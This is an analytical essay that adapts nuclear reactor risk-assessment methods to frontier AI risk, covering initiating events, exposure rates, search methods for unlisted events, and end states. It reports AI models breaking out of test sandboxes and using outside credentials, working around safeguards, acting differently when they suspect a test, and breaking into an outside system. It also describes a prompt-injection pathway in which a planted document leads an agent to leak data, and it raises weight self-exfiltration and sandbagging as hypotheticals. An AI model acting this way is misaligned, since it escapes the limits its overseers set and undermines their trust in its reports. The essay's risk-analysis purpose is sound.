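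The 20 cases are the attempts that got past the filter. An analyst who adds "filter fails, 1 in 100" as the first branch of an event tree that starts from them would count the filter twice, get 0.2 cases a year and understate the risk a hundredfold. The tree can also validly start from the 2,000 attempts and have the filter as its first branch, which gives the same 20 cases a year. That version suits a developer who wants to know how much the filter reduces the risk. Starting from the 20 cases suits someone studying account monitoring or the defences of possible targets.

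For internal events, such as a pipe that breaks on its own, ANS treats "hazard event" and "initiating event" as synonyms. An agent that exceeds its permissions during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved, is a comparable internal event.

### Capabilities as hazards

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also keeps the source of harm separate from the event. Chin classes a model's capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use: the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapons programme. For each of six risks, the paper then lists a hazard, an event and a consequence. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

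| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Model with CBRN capabilities | Release of a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
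| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Loss of human autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Destabilised geopolitical environment | Any of many triggers | International conflict and war |

The biological scenario begins when someone develops and deploys a biological design tool, a specialised AI system for designing things such as proteins. A malicious actor uses the tool to help design, produce and release a biological agent that harms people. Chin places possible countermeasures at both ends of the scenario, with developers reducing what the tool can do and governments reducing the likelihood or severity of a pandemic.

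Calling the tool's capability a hazard seems right, but the scenario's event comes too late to be the initiating event in a study of the developer's safeguards. By the time somebody releases a biological agent, every filter and access control has failed or never applied. In nuclear terms, the release is closer to core damage, or even to radioactive material escaping from containment. It would still be a sensible starting point for a separate study of how well hospitals and public health agencies contain an outbreak. Chin uses a general definition of an event, "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", which includes neither normal operation nor a response.

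Some of the six risks have no initiating event. Chin says that environmental harm accumulates continuously and that no single event triggers it. The displacement of human labour looks similar. A model of the trend would be more useful here than an event tree, because any threshold an analyst chose as the event, such as the loss of half of all jobs, would be arbitrary.

Gradual change can still create the conditions for a sudden event. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators traced the fall to one large sell order and the automated selling that followed. The hazard was the markets' dependence on fast trading algorithms, which had developed over years, and the sell order is a reasonable initiating event.

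### Deliberate attacks

The nuclear field offers less guidance on attackers than on earthquakes. The only kind of hazard that ANS explicitly excludes from its standard is accidents caused by deliberate security threats, such as sabotage and terrorism. American plants handle these under separate federal security rules, which describe a "design basis threat", the kind of attacker that a plant must be able to defend against. Inspectors test the defence with exercises in which a mock attack force tries to reach vital equipment. An operator can't satisfy the rules by arguing that an attack is improbable, because the assessment assumes that one happens.

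The separation makes sense because attackers study the defences before they choose a target and a method, whereas the rate of earthquakes doesn't depend on how strong the plant is. If one developer improves its filters, some attackers will switch to another company's model and others will try harder, so the frequency of attempts changes together with the chance that each succeeds. An attacker can also make two safeguards fail at once, even if that might happen by chance only once in a million years.

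A study of AI misuse must include attackers, but it can take a conditional approach. The analyst specifies the attacker's skills and resources, assumes an attempt takes place, and estimates how likely the safeguards are to hold. Red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, provide evidence for this estimate. The resulting probability per attempt is good enough for comparing two filters, but not for checking a limit on expected deaths per year, which also depends on how often attempts occur.

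An annual figure also needs the number of attempts. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues describe as the most mature attempt to put numbers on cyber risk, breaks the problem into threat event frequency, vulnerability and the size of the loss. Threat event frequency is how often attackers act against something of value, whether or not they succeed. Vulnerability is the probability that such an act causes a loss. Multiplying the two gives loss event frequency:

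loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

With 500 attacks a year and a vulnerability of 2 percent, a company would expect 10 loss events a year. If each cost $200,000, the expected loss would be $2 million a year. In practice, analysts using FAIR enter a range of values for each factor and sample from those ranges at random many times to get a range of results.

A threat event is roughly what ANS would call a hazard event. A loss event comes later than a nuclear initiating event, because by then the defences have failed and the loss has occurred. Starting an event tree with the loss event frequency would therefore count the same defences twice.

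FAIR is useful for analysing AI misuse mainly because it separates the two frequencies. An AI model might lead more people to attempt attacks, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or both, and these effects require different safeguards. But Jackson and colleagues point out that FAIR and similar methods were built for human attackers whose characteristics change slowly. They do not represent attacks by an AI system itself, or capabilities that improve from month to month.

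### Misalignment that is present from the start

A model is misaligned if it tends to pursue ends that its developer did not intend. The misalignment is latent until the tendency shows in the model's behaviour. Misalignment that training produces is present before anyone uses the model, so it is a standing condition.

The closest nuclear parallel to latent misalignment is a backup generator with a hidden defect. The defect harms nobody until the power fails and the generator doesn't start. Analysts treat the loss of power as the initiating event and assign the generator a probability of failing on demand. Latent misalignment has at least three candidate initiating events.

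Deployment is the candidate initiating event with the clearest date, because developers know when they first use a model, often inside the company before the public gets access. But deployment is planned, and it requires no response beyond the usual monitoring. If it were the initiating event, it would be the same for every model, so analysts would learn little from the event tree about what went wrong with a particular one.

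Another choice is the first opportunity, such as the moment an agent comes across a password that would let it escape supervision. This is closest to a demand on the faulty generator, and testers can create opportunities to see what a model does. However, opportunities arise during normal operation, because companies give agents passwords to do their work. What counts as an opportunity also depends on the model, since a stronger model may be able to exploit a software flaw that a weaker one would never notice.

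The first harmful act is clearly a departure from normal operation, but waiting for harm may leave no time to respond. If a model secretly copied its own weights to an outside computer, recovery might become impossible before the model caused any measurable damage.

An unauthorised action, whether or not it does harm, is a better choice of initiating event than a harmful act or an opportunity. It comes earlier than the harmful act and is easier to observe than an opportunity, and harmless cases provide data that a definition based on harm would discard. The number of opportunities for such an action is then the exposure, and misalignment affects the probability that the model acts on one. The definition still misses some routes to harm, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research while staying within its permissions.

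Multiplying these quantities gives an average, which can hide how widely the possible outcomes differ. Suppose a model has 10,000 opportunities a year to take an unauthorised action, and there is a 1 percent chance that it is misaligned. A misaligned model acts on 1 opportunity in 10, while an aligned one never does. The average is 10 unauthorised actions a year, but because every copy of the model has the same training, there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of about 1,000. An analyst should report those two cases separately.

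Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its *Risk Report*. It considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. This is an estimate of the probability that a condition exists, not of a frequency. Anthropic assesses context-dependent misalignment separately. If a model misbehaves only in certain circumstances, their occurrence can serve as the demand, and testers can at least try to estimate how often they occur.

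### Per year, per model, per query or per task

The frequencies of nuclear initiating events are given per reactor-year, which works because one power reactor running for a year is reasonably comparable with another. A "model-year" would be much less informative about misuse, since a year of operation would count the same for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. It might be adequate for theft of the weights, where the number of places that store them matters more than the number of users.

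A rate per query works well for filters, which check one request or answer at a time. But a person planning an attack may send hundreds of queries and needs only some of them to work. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 percent chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal.

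For agents, a rate per task is more natural, though tasks may last anywhere from a minute to a day. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single stretches of model output). A long task can require hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent, each task had 200 completions, and the workarounds were spread evenly, about 2 percent of tasks would contain at least one. The share would be lower if the workarounds clustered in a few difficult tasks.

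Whatever the unit, society experiences harm per year, so the analyst eventually has to convert:

events per year = exposures per year × probability of the event per exposure

### From a sandbox test to a yearly rate

Much of the public evidence covers only the second factor. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement in how the models behave when they have the opportunity. The results don't give a yearly frequency for either model, because they don't measure how often such opportunities arise.

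If a company runs a million agent tasks a year and 1 in 1,000 has a comparable weakness with something useful behind it, there are 1,000 exposures a year, and the test rates imply 31 events for Mythos 5.2 and 390 for Mythos 5. If only 1 task in 100,000 does, the figures are 0.31 and 3.9. The estimate for Mythos 5 is nearly thirteen times as high in both cases, but the difference would disappear if customers met such situations thirteen times as often with Mythos 5.2.

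Exposure may also rise with capability. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) note in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox and can take more serious actions once outside. Siren, the Anthropic test they describe, gives models routine tasks with something helpful just outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether the initiating event is defined as reaching outside or as misaligned behaviour once outside. Simple deployment measures cut how often the models reached outside by up to 96 percent, so a rate measured without them would not apply to a product that has them.

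Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises the company for not estimating how far, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, an analyst can't correct the 3.1 percent figure for this effect.

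The rate of real incidents also depends on the denominator. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or 1 in 47,000. It later found a fourth case in transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as severe, or about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because Anthropic deliberately made this search broad, including many tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

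The number of exposures can also change while a model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests, so the same model would now have fewer chances to act on outside systems in those tests. To estimate a yearly rate for ordinary use, an analyst would need to know how many tasks agents do, how many of those tasks offer a route to outside systems, and how often using that route would help with the task.

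## Searching for initiating events when uses are open-ended

An analyst can estimate a yearly rate only for events that someone has thought to list. Regulators and operators have corrected the lists for American light-water reactors over decades. Frontier AI models have no comparable list, and people keep finding new uses for them. The closest nuclear parallel is a new type of reactor with little or no operating history. The NRC wrote Regulatory Guide 1.254, its procedure for finding initiating events, with such reactors in mind.

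### From the worst imaginable accident to a blank sheet

In the early years of nuclear power, designers and regulators found accidents mainly by imagining them. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the US government's Reactor Safeguards Committee from 1947 to 1949, described its method in an account quoted by the NRC. The committee asked the planner of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment that would make it impossible. Its members then tried to think of a worse accident. If they found a plausible one, they judged the planner's analysis inadequate.

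Teller's procedure had a clear stopping point, but it depended on the imagination of a few people. In 1959 Clifford Beck, describing the regulators' approach, doubted that anyone could define a "credible accident" objectively or be sure of having examined every one. He still thought the search often made plants much safer.

Regulators then turned to lists, publishing example accidents in 1966 and a full review plan for light-water reactors in 1975. They expanded the plan in 1981, after Three Mile Island. They never wrote an equivalent for other reactor types, because few companies applied to build them and the designs varied too much.

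When companies began to propose new reactor designs, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected to relying on the old lists. In a 2019 letter, it warned that people tend to believe new designs are perfect, especially designs meant to eliminate the accidents that dominated the risk of earlier ones. In 2020 and 2021, it called for systematic searches to compensate for gaps in knowledge, and for a licensing route with extra testing and monitoring, similar to prototype testing. In a last letter, in October 2021, it asked that the initial search not use existing lists at all.

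The NRC adopted this as a search from a "blank sheet of paper". The agency names three pitfalls of starting from a list. Analysts may carry over assumptions about the design without noticing. They tend to check which listed events apply to their plant and forget to look for events missing from the list. The list may also be out of date.

All three pitfalls are easy to find in AI. Analysts writing a list for chatbots might assume that a person reads each answer before anything happens, which is not true of an agent that runs commands. A developer that checks its model against the usual categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, can work through them all without asking what else could go wrong. A list can also become outdated within months as new models and tools arrive.

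### The steps, tried on an AI model

The search begins with a team of at least three people who between them know the plant's design, its operation, the physics and the methods of analysis. An AI developer can copy this step with different specialists, including people who know how criminals plan cyberattacks. The team also has to know what customers have built with the model, and the developer may not have that information.

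Next, the team lists every source of radioactive material in every operating state. Besides the core, these include spent fuel, waste systems and, in some molten-salt reactors, equipment that processes fuel while the plant runs. The list can be close to complete because engineers can trace where the material is. The AI counterpart, an inventory of dangerous capabilities, is always provisional because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. For AI, the instruction to cover every operating state is more useful than the inventory, because the team would then have to count capability testing, such as AISI's, as one of those states.

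For each source, the team identifies the barriers between it and the outside world, such as the containment building. A developer can likewise list filters, account checks and limits on an agent's permissions, although these barriers differ between products and most of them disappear once the weights are public. Unlike reactor fuel, an agent may also search for a way around a restriction.

The team then defines the safety functions, the systems and operators that perform each one, and the minimum performance that counts as success. For a reactor, physics determines much of this, because the fuel gives off heat that cooling systems must remove at a certain rate. For an AI model, people have to choose both the function and the standard. To define "withhold help with weapons", they have to decide where legitimate biology ends. Whether a filter that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests is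 good enough depends on how many times an attacker can try.

Analysts can search for initiating events inductively, by starting from a fault and working out what would happen, or deductively, by starting from a bad outcome and working out how it could come about. The NRC advises them to consider combining methods, especially for designs with little operating experience.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an inductive method, a team examines a system part by part, using guide words to identify possible deviations from the intended behaviour. Suppose an agent is meant to ask a person for approval before it deletes files. The team might take "no" to mean that the agent never asks, "late" that it asks after deleting, and "other than" that it deletes different files from the ones it described. The team can identify these deviations without knowing what the customer will use the agent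 for, which makes the method attractive for a general-purpose system.

Failure modes and effects analysis, another inductive method, lists the ways each component can fail. It works best on hardware. The NRC notes that industry and regulators have not agreed on what "software failure" means. Neural networks are harder still because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, they do not divide easily into parts with separate functions. An analyst could use the method on the filters, logs and permission system around a model, but would learn little from it about the model itself.

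The main deductive method for finding initiating events is the master logic diagram. It puts the unwanted end state at the top and divides it into narrower categories until specific initiating events appear at the bottom. Analysts try to make each level complete before going down to the next. For AI, the top level can be made complete by dividing harms into those somebody intended and those nobody intended. Completeness can't be guaranteed in the same way at lower levels, because there is no natural limit to the ways people can persuade a model to do something, whereas a reactor's categories can follow its barriers and physical processes.

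After the search, the team groups events that need a similar response. It compares its results with existing lists only towards the end, and explains any differences. It also reviews operating experience so that the list includes every event that has already happened. Independent reviewers check the work. The NRC expects the team to repeat the search as the design develops and to revisit the list throughout the plant's life.

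AI developers can do all of this, but the final check is weaker for them. Public incident records are short, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a similar plant is when a new model can do things its predecessor could not. A list that passes the check would be as good as earlier lists, but those may all omit the same initiating events.

### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework, PRA for AI, for this open-ended search. They deliberately favour breadth over depth, on the grounds that a mediocre answer to the right question is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a taxonomy of "aspects", which are features of the AI system or of the world it affects:

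| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning, autonomy, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Software engineering, life sciences, critical systems |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act | Access to tools, access controls, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Where harm occurs | People's privacy, public institutions, ecosystems |

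The taxonomy has five levels, from these four categories down to individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to cover the whole field, but the hazards at the lowest level are only examples, and assessors have to add those that fit their own system. Categories may overlap, because the designers preferred counting something twice to missing it.

Assessors then apply bottleneck analysis to each aspect. They hold everything else fixed, raise that aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what new harms become possible. For example, they might ask how well a system would have to coordinate different kinds of reasoning before it could carry out a sophisticated deception. They can also vary conditions in society, asking how much worse people's shared sources of knowledge would have to become before an existing AI system could exploit them on a large scale.

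Changing one aspect at a time can miss a harm that needs moderate increases in several, so deeper versions of the assessment also examine aspects in pairs. The published taxonomy has about 60 aspects, which makes roughly 1,800 pairs and more than 30,000 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues don't expect anyone to go through the larger groups systematically, and suggest drawing on known threats and threats that assessors think of themselves. One of their examples combines strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system.

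Assessors also look separately for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. The two can combine in a system that plans well but understands the side effects of its plans poorly, so it might carry out a dangerous plan efficiently.

### From a poisoned document to a leak

The framework describes each route to harm as a risk pathway with six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that answers questions using documents it looks up in a knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in that knowledge base.

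| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | Feature of the system where the pathway begins | The system can take in outside documents |
| Source hazard | Danger close to that feature | Someone could plant a document with false data or instructions |
| Intermediate step | A state on the way to harm | The system adds the document to its knowledge base |
| Propagation operator | How the risk spreads or changes | The agent retrieves the text during a routine query and acts on it |
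| Terminal hazard | Last stage before harm | The agent sends sensitive data to an unauthorised person |
| Terminal aspect | Where the harm occurs | People's privacy and security |

None of the six elements is an initiating event in the nuclear sense, although Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to specify one when they write a scenario. The first two rows are standing conditions. The best candidate is the system's addition of the document, because it happens at a definite time and calls for a response, in this case finding and removing the document. The attacker's attempt to plant the document may or may not lead to that event, just as an earthquake may or may not cut a nuclear plant's power.

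The elements also have no separate place for safeguards, so an analyst would have to add them as branches to turn the pathway into an event tree. One branch could be a scan of documents after they enter the knowledge base, and another could be a rule that stops the agent from emailing strangers.

Assessors can build a pathway in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the source, such as advanced reasoning, and traces how it could lead to the exploitation of a software flaw, then to disrupted infrastructure and harm to society. Backward chaining starts from a harm and works back to what it requires. Mass manipulation, for example, might require detailed psychological modelling, and therefore strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. These directions correspond respectively to the inductive and deductive methods in the nuclear guide. A pathway found only by backward chaining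 shows that the forward search was incomplete.

For each scenario, the assessors estimate severity and likelihood in broad bands because no one knows enough to justify exact probabilities. There are six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine likelihood bands, from at least 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion over the assessment period. Assessors choose a likelihood band by multiplying conditional probabilities along the pathway, then use a table to convert the severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

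The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and does not add up the scenarios. Milder scenarios therefore can't lower the result, as they would in an average. The result is also less sensitive to omissions, because a missing scenario changes it only if that scenario would have had the highest level. But the maximum doesn't show how risk accumulates across scenarios. A hundred independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same harm, together give a chance of about 1 in 100, while the report card would show the level for 1 in 10,000.

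A taxonomy filled with examples is also a kind of predefined list, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on its categories. Its upper levels are less likely to cause anchoring than a list of past accidents, because they are derived from what any system needs to perceive, decide and act. The example hazards are more likely to cause it than the upper levels are. A team could reduce the anchoring by writing its own scenarios before reading the examples, the order the NRC recommends for reactors.

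The 2025 paper does not include a full assessment of a frontier model, and the workbook that implements the method was at that time an early version in its first user tests. There is therefore little evidence yet on whether the taxonomy helps assessors find events that an experienced team would miss without it.

### Actors, targets and vectors

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, starts with the attacker. It describes each misuse scenario by an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the type of attack. For cyberattacks, it takes the actors from a five-level scale by the research institute RAND, which runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors come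 from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

These categories give 560 combinations. The researchers first remove implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that are common in historical data. From the rest, they choose scenarios that cover the different ways AI could help an attacker: improving an attack, increasing the number of attacks, or making a new kind of attack possible. Cyber experts check the choices.

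The researchers cut so many scenarios because each one kept needs a detailed quantitative study, which can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work. At that pace, one panel would need more than 46 years to study all 560 scenarios one at a time. Murray and colleagues describe the choice of scenarios in PRA for AI as systematic but "potentially overwhelming".

The researchers acknowledge that selecting scenarios by history favours those that have been common in the past and could miss a combination in which the actor, the target and the vector are all new. Their example is an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with AI worms. They consider this bias tolerable over a 12-month horizon because novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk in that time.

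That may be right for total financial damage, but novel events did occur within the period. The paper appeared in December 2025, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face seven months later. No human attacker directed them, so the event doesn't fit on a scale of human attackers. SaferAI designed its cyber models to cover misuse, not such accidents. Even so, a developer that searched for initiating events only with this grid would have had no reason to list this one.

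PRA for AI would do better here, since its aspects include autonomy and access to tools, and an assessor would have to consider both. It would probably do worse at identifying a particular criminal group that attacks hospitals with a particular kind of malware, because the taxonomy doesn't require assessors to be that specific about who attacks whom. Its breadth also leaves assessors less time for each pathway, so they may overlook a shared weakness that defeats two safeguards at once.

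Both methods depend on how people divide up the problem beforehand, so either could miss harm that arises only when different companies' agents interact.

### The sequence that nobody listed

The completeness objection applies to any method that adds up risks from a list. The true risk has two parts:

true risk = Σ (risk of listed sequences) + Σ (risk of unlisted sequences)

The analyst adds up the risk from the sequences included in the model. Unless the model has an explicit allowance for the sequences left out, it sets their risk to zero. Since no sequence has a negative risk, these omissions can only make the total too low.

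SaferAI's calculations contain a clear case. Suppose an attacker can reach a goal by either of two independent routes, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Analysts often add a "leak" term for routes that they have not modelled:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Murray and colleagues set the leak, the probability that an attacker succeeds by a route not in the model, to zero for simplicity, and say they don't claim to have included every route. Omitting the leak matters more when the known routes are less likely to succeed. With invented probabilities of 10 and 20 percent for two known routes, the attacker succeeds 28 percent of the time with no leak and about 32 percent with a leak of 5 percent. If defenders reduce the known routes to 1 and 2 percent, the attacker succeeds about 3 percent of the time without the leak and about 8 percent with it.

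Leaving routes out of a risk model therefore matters most when safeguards against the known routes are strong, which is also when a developer is most likely to present a low risk estimate as proof of safety. It matters less for some other uses of the model, such as comparing how well two filters block a listed route, because the unlisted routes may be the same in both cases.

One reply to the objection is that each event on a list is a group that can include causes nobody has named. If the event is "the model gives dangerous help that its filters should have blocked", a jailbreak invented next year already belongs to it. This works only if the analyst estimates the frequency of the whole group, for example by auditing a random sample of conversations. Adding up the frequencies of known jailbreak techniques would leave out the unknown ones. Grouping also fails for an event that needs a response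 nobody has prepared.

A second reply is to design for a bounding scenario. For each group of initiating events, the NRC has analysts choose cases that cover the greatest challenges to the safety equipment, combining several events or exaggerating their consequences if necessary. If the plant can withstand the bounding case, it should also withstand milder events in the group, including ones that nobody listed. The amount of fuel and energy in a reactor limits how bad a case can be, but there is no equivalent limit on an attacker's ingenuity or on what the next AI model can do.

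Bounding can still work for a narrow part of an AI system, such as the test environments that AISI wants to be safe however the model behaves. If testers assume that the agent will try every available route to the internet, they need to identify all the routes but not the agent's possible reasons for trying them. Finding every route is difficult, but it is much more like an ordinary engineering problem.

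Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody has foreseen, but they don't say how large it should be. One way to set it is to count past surprises. If 4 of a developer's last 20 incidents fitted no group on its earlier list, the listed groups accounted for 16, and the analyst could raise the estimated frequency of incidents by a quarter. This correction is reasonable for common, minor events, but analysts can learn little from it about rare catastrophes, and it covers only incidents that someone noticed.

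Risk analysts could estimate how many initiating events they have missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 40 initiating events and the other 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 50. If the searches were independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60, so about 10 are missing. Teams with similar training tend to find and miss the same events, which makes the estimate too low. Analysts can therefore use the method to detect that a list is incomplete, but not to confirm that it is complete.

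Developers can also revise the list after incidents and near misses. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest setting triggers in advance, such as a major model update or a newly discovered exploit, and naming a person responsible for starting the new assessment. This process has worked for reactors partly because the plants change slowly, so a lesson from one year still applies in the next. A lesson about an AI model may apply less well to its successor. Revision also comes too late if the first event is catastrophic.

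The advisory committee's idea of prototype testing deals with part of that problem. A developer can release a model to a small group and monitor it closely for events that are not on the list, while few people are exposed. If 10,000 independent tasks produce no such event, the rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, provided the monitoring would have caught one. If the rate were at that limit, a million tasks a week after full release would still produce about 300 unlisted events a week. New users may also bring tasks that the small group never tried.

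## End states and a counterpart to core damage frequency

Every sequence in a risk model needs an end state. Nuclear analysts usually choose core damage, which occurs before anyone outside the plant is harmed, and compare plants by how often they expect it to happen. An analyst who wants a similar headline number for AI needs an end state that also comes before outside harm and whose expected frequency can be compared across systems.

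### Why core damage is a good stand-in for harm

Core damage has four properties that make it a useful surrogate for harm to the public:

1. It has a physical definition that analysts can check by calculation.
2. It happens inside the plant, where the operator knows the equipment and keeps records of its failures.
3. It comes before nearly all large releases, because the fuel retains its radioactive material unless something damages it. (Spent fuel in storage is the main exception.)
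4. Analysts can estimate its frequency without modelling the public. They don't need to know which way the wind will blow or how fast a town can evacuate.

Leaving out harm to the public saves a great deal of work. In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), White notes that a plant would have to keep a full Level 3 study up to date to check directly whether it meets the NRC's limits on deaths (its quantitative health objectives). White wrote the paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors.

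An agreed end state also lets the NRC compare incidents in which nobody was harmed. After an incident, its staff calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, given what had already gone wrong. According to Siu and colleagues, a higher probability generally leads to a larger and more thorough inspection. AI testers have no such common scale. AISI could describe how narrowly some of the attacks in its July test had failed, but it had no agreed end state whose probability it could calculate.

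A surrogate is still only part of the risk. If all severe harm passes through the surrogate state, then:

frequency of severe harm = frequency of the surrogate state × P(severe harm | surrogate state)

Core damage frequency is the first factor. Ranking plants by it makes sense if the second factor is similar across plants. A limit on it protects the public if the limit is low enough even for the worst plausible value of the second factor.

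NRC staff took this cautious approach when they derived their surrogate objectives for large light-water reactors. Besides the limit on core damage frequency, White lists a large release frequency below 1 in a million per year and a probability below 1 in 10 that the containment fails once the core is damaged. The staff assumed a reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts and an accident in which the release bypasses the containment building. A 5-megawatt microreactor has about one five-hundredth of that power and far less radioactive material to release, so the same objectives may be much stricter than its risk justifies.

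The NRC had already faced this problem when it tried to define "large release". According to NRC's *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009), the staff could not find a simple definition that wasn't several orders of magnitude more conservative than the health objectives. In 1993 the commissioners voted unanimously to end the effort to define the term.

### Reactors that core damage does not fit

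In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid, so molten fuel is normal during operation. Some gas-cooled designs use small coated fuel particles that each retain their own radioactive material. Such a core may not fail at any single moment. If engineers invented a different substitute for core damage for every design, the resulting frequencies would not be comparable.

Under RA-S-1.4, the 2021 standard for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, analysts instead track the radioactive material that leaves the plant. They group sequences into release categories by what material escapes, how much and when. They then estimate how often the public would suffer specified consequences. GlobalSpec's *New safety standard issued for advanced non-light water reactors* lists radiation dose, health effects and property damage among the standard's metrics, and compares the standard's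 scope to that of a full Level 3 study.

These metrics suit any reactor, but they lack two of the four advantages of core damage. The outcome lies outside the plant, and estimating it requires a model of weather and population. The NRC endorsed the standard for trial use in March 2022. Its revised guide, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), is also for trial use.

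The NRC found it harder to agree on a limit than on what to measure. When its staff drafted Part 53, a set of licensing rules intended for any type of reactor, they wanted to require applicants to meet the health objectives. The agency had used these objectives to inform its decisions since 1986, but never as a formal condition for a licence. All four commissioners rejected the change, for different reasons. Caputo wanted to keep the objectives only as a gauge of safety. Wright preferred to let applicants choose their metrics, which could still include the health objectives or core damage frequency. Hanson, the chair, thought a single mandatory metric might be needlessly inflexible. Crowell observed that the older rules did not need a measure of total risk because their many detailed requirements together served as the case for safety.

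In March 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff to require a "comprehensive plant risk metric" that approximates the total risk from the facility. The final Part 53 rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (NRC, 2026), took effect on April 29, 2026. Under the rule, applicants propose both the metrics and their limits, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). In August the NRC published a draft of Regulatory Guide 1.263, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes methods its staff would accept for developing the metrics and limits.

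Critics disagree about what is wrong with this arrangement. In its comments on the proposed rule, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) asked for more freedom, including to use qualitative metrics. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the final rule for introducing the new metrics "without a clear baseline" and never defining how safe is safe enough. Both complaints are reasonable. A metric that suits every design leaves room for judgment about the limit, so applicants can't be sure in advance what the regulator will accept.

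White gives a good reason to measure total risk anyway. Limits on the dose from any single accident cover the events expected in a fleet of plants, but they may not cover events rarer than about 1 in 10,000 per year. Under one common procedure, analysts can also set aside individual sequences rarer than 1 in 2 million per year. Together, such sequences could still add up to a significant risk. White adds that the metric should be one requirement among several, because the uncertainties are too large for regulators to base a licensing decision on it alone.

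### Final harm above a threshold

For AI, the most direct choice of end state is severe harm itself. Two American laws and at least one developer have quantified it. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of what a frontier model might "materially contribute" to. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm"; later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm".

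| Text | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" | "at least one billion dollars" in damages |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars" of economic damage |

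A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could count under both laws but fall far short of OpenAI's definition. An analyst who reports the probability of "catastrophe" therefore has to state the threshold.

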